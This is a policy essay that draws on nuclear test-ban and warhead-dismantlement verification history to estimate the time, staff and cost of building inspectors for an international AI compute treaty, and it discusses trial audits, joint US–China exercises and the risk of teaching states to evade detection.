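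More than 25 countries joined the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, launched in December 2014. Its members divided the dismantling of a weapon into 14 steps and worked out what inspectors could check at each. In 2019, France and Germany hosted an exercise at a research centre in Jülich, where an international team monitored the dismantling of a mock warhead. Russia and China sent observers in the early years but did not stay, so the partnership has trained few people from either country, though their warheads are among the most important to verify.

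These exercises showed that people from states without nuclear weapons can do much of the work. They can apply seals, check records, take measurements and negotiate access without knowing how a warhead is built. They have more trouble judging whether a host's restrictions are reasonable, because they have never worked in a weapons plant. Swapping roles is one way to learn this. An engineer from a country without frontier AI companies could similarly spend a week trying to hide a training run from American inspectors.

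VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verification, wanted to combine the two approaches in a new group of scientific experts on disarmament. In 2017 it consulted 33 researchers, diplomats and policymakers at workshops in Vienna and Pretoria. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) reports that they thought the group should train people over the medium to long term and include experts from states with and without nuclear weapons. Scientists would do most of the work, but lawyers and policymakers would meet them from time to time.

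### How much time is there?

The table compares how long earlier preparations took with what researchers expect for AI.

| Task | Time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide seismic monitoring | 8 years to the first global test, 18 to continuous operation | Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1995 |
| A full exercise on warhead dismantlement | About 2 years | Britain and Norway, 2007 to 2009 |
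| A chemical weapons inspectorate | About 4 years from signing the treaty to the first inspections | OPCW, 1993 to 1997 |
| Basic training for a nuclear inspector | About 3 months, then work beside experienced colleagues | IAEA |
| Verification hardware for AI chips | From 2 years to never | Range of expert views in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief |
| Verifying rules on data-centre computing | About 5 years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
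| International institutions for AI | "Years or decades" | Belfield |

*Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018), the report of a conference held at Wilton Park that year, says that developing verification methods for many states will take decades.

Estimates for AI depend heavily on funding and political priority. Optimists in the UN brief think tens of millions of dollars would be enough to mass-produce verification hardware, while pessimists think no amount would. Nobody has built such hardware and had a hostile government attack it, so it is hard to say who is right.

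AI also changes while people prepare. According to Console, the data flowing through the seismic system grew from 3.1 megabytes a day in 1991 to 36 gigabytes today, a factor of about 11,600 in 34 years. If the computing used to train the largest models kept doubling every six months, it would grow by that factor in less than seven years. Seismologists also had an advantage because an explosion in 1996 shook the ground much as one had in 1976, whereas the signs of a training run keep changing.

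Growth in computing power makes it easier to introduce new hardware. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip contains a verification device. After three years, chips with the device would provide seven-eighths of the total. But the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips in use today would still exist unless their owners scrapped them, and a few hundred of them could complete a training run that the MIRI draft forbids. States would need people to find and count the old chips for years after the new ones went on sale.

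Training enough people also takes time. A programme that recruited 50 AI engineers a year and lost 15% of its engineers each year would take until its fourth year to reach the 150 that the modest inspectorate needs. If it recruited 100 a year, it would pass 150 in its second year, but it might struggle to find that many recruits.

Wiblin, who wants AI development to slow down, cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. Many forecasters expect full automation to take much longer. If it happens that soon, a five-year programme would finish too late, and governments would have to rely on human inspectors, seals and company records. That is a reason to train people in these simpler methods first, while engineers work on the devices.

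### What could start now

**Reporting and trial inspections** need no new hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests starting with companies' own reports and cryptographically protected audit trails. Belfield describes a way for an auditor to test a company's reports without learning anything about the computation itself. The auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

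The trial audits in Belfield's plan could start before an international agency exists. If, for each trial, a team of six spent five days at a willing data centre and its analysts spent another 20 person-days on the records, 12 trials a year would take 600 person-days. That is less than the work of three full-time employees, and would cost about $1 million a year at IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee. Inspectors would learn only what an honest data centre looks like unless the operators planted some dummy chips or hid a small training run, but a new inspectorate would need that knowledge too.

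The working group that the Center for American Progress proposes could run a joint technical exercise that follows the seismic model. The United States and China would each set up a small cluster, run a mix of permitted and forbidden jobs, and give the same records to American and Chinese analysts, who would then compare their conclusions. The two teams might agree as rarely as the four seismic centres did in 1991, and it would be better to discover that in an exercise than during a dispute. Two clusters of 64 H100s each would cost about $4 million in total at 2025 prices, though China might prefer to use its own processors.

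The countries could make the exercise part of a small agreement. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources for a shared goal can already be verified, because the partners can see how the money and equipment are used. One such agreement could fund a joint laboratory for verification research, where staff could gain experience while working on harder problems.

Fellowships and a reserve roster would bring in people who aren't ready to change careers. Fifty one-year fellowships at $250,000 each would cost $12.5 million. A roster like UNMOVIC's could keep former fellows available, with refresher courses on new chips and AI training methods. If 300 people each spent two weeks a year on these courses, the total would be 3,000 working days, or about 14 full-time jobs.

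**The incident channel** is a more immediate reason to hire technical staff. Keeping one technical expert and one interpreter on duty at all times would take about ten people in each country and cost $3.5 million a year on IFP's assumption. Between incidents, these staff could run exercises and get to know their counterparts, which would help if the two governments later discussed limits.

**Drafting** requires the fewest resources. Wiblin expects public demand for action to rise sharply after another serious AI incident, when many legislators will know little about the subject. He therefore wants people to write good laws now. Treaty lawyers and engineers could also start drafting definitions of a training run. Wiblin also suggests that Congress ask AI companies to state under oath which models they are training and how much computing power they are using. The answers would be a rough first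 version of the declarations that a treaty would require, and officials would quickly learn which terms companies interpret differently.

The trials, clusters, fellowships and American incident staff would together cost about $21 million in the first year, roughly a sixth of what BIS spends on enforcing export controls.

### What governments have funded

Governments have put most of their money into institutes that test models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no team for verifying how companies use their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may get much more money for enforcement if Congress approves it, but its officers would mostly look for smuggled chips.

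Public money for verifying an AI treaty is harder to find. The government-funded team on Lucid Computing's testbed does the kind of work an inspectorate would need, but on a small scale.

The new US Congress could change this. Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, well short of the 290 and 67 needed to override a presidential veto. He suggests adding money for CAISSI to bills that the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. This seems more realistic than a separate AI law, but it is still only a suggestion. Even if CAISSI got the money, it would probably spend it on testing models unless Congress specified otherwise.

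The seismic work shows that the superpowers don't have to take the lead. Sweden proposed the Group, provided all its chairmen and ran one of the international centres. A country such as Singapore or Switzerland could host a similar group on compute, as long as American and Chinese engineers took part.

### Could preparation backfire?

Anyone who learns how inspectors detect cheating also learns how to avoid detection. In 1995, American diplomats showed Indian officials satellite evidence of preparations for a nuclear test, to persuade them to cancel it. India did not test that year, but it reportedly learned what the satellites could see. In 1998 it hid its preparations well enough that its tests surprised American intelligence. Seismometers around the world still recorded the main explosion. A forbidden training run would leave no such signal, so the risk of teaching evasion is greater for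 AI than it was for nuclear tests.

Harack and colleagues include "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. In joint exercises, this would mean that both countries know how a network tap works but not which records the other will check or what its analysts look for. Each government could also run its most revealing tests alone. Some knowledge would still leak, but if the countries kept everything secret, each would be unlikely to trust a method that only the other had tested.

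Exercises could also expose company secrets. The British and Norwegians avoided a similar problem by using cobalt, and AI engineers could use published models, public data and older chips. But such an exercise doesn't test whether the safeguards would protect anything valuable. The UN brief describes a possible next step, in which a developer and an evaluator both read the code, run it on data that each keeps private, and learn only the result. It warns that today's hardware probably can't keep the data safe from a determined state, so companies should start with data whose exposure would do little harm.

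The historical record gives less support to the fear that technical work will commit a state to limits it doesn't want. India and Pakistan sent experts to the Group of Scientific Experts, but neither has signed the test-ban treaty, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The United States stayed in the Group after President Reagan decided in 1982 not to resume negotiations on a ban. VERTIC reports that Dahlman concluded from his years as chairman that scientists can prepare without any commitment to negotiate. Preparation can still put political pressure on a government, which finds it harder to reject a limit as unverifiable once its own engineers have helped show that inspectors can check it.

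A technical group can also give governments an excuse to wait. The nuclear powers kept testing weapons for most of the Group's twenty years, and could point to its meetings as evidence that they took a ban seriously. A compute group that waited eight years for its first joint exercise would almost certainly be too late. Its founders could require that exercise within a year, using whatever chips and methods were available, and publish the results even if they were embarrassing.
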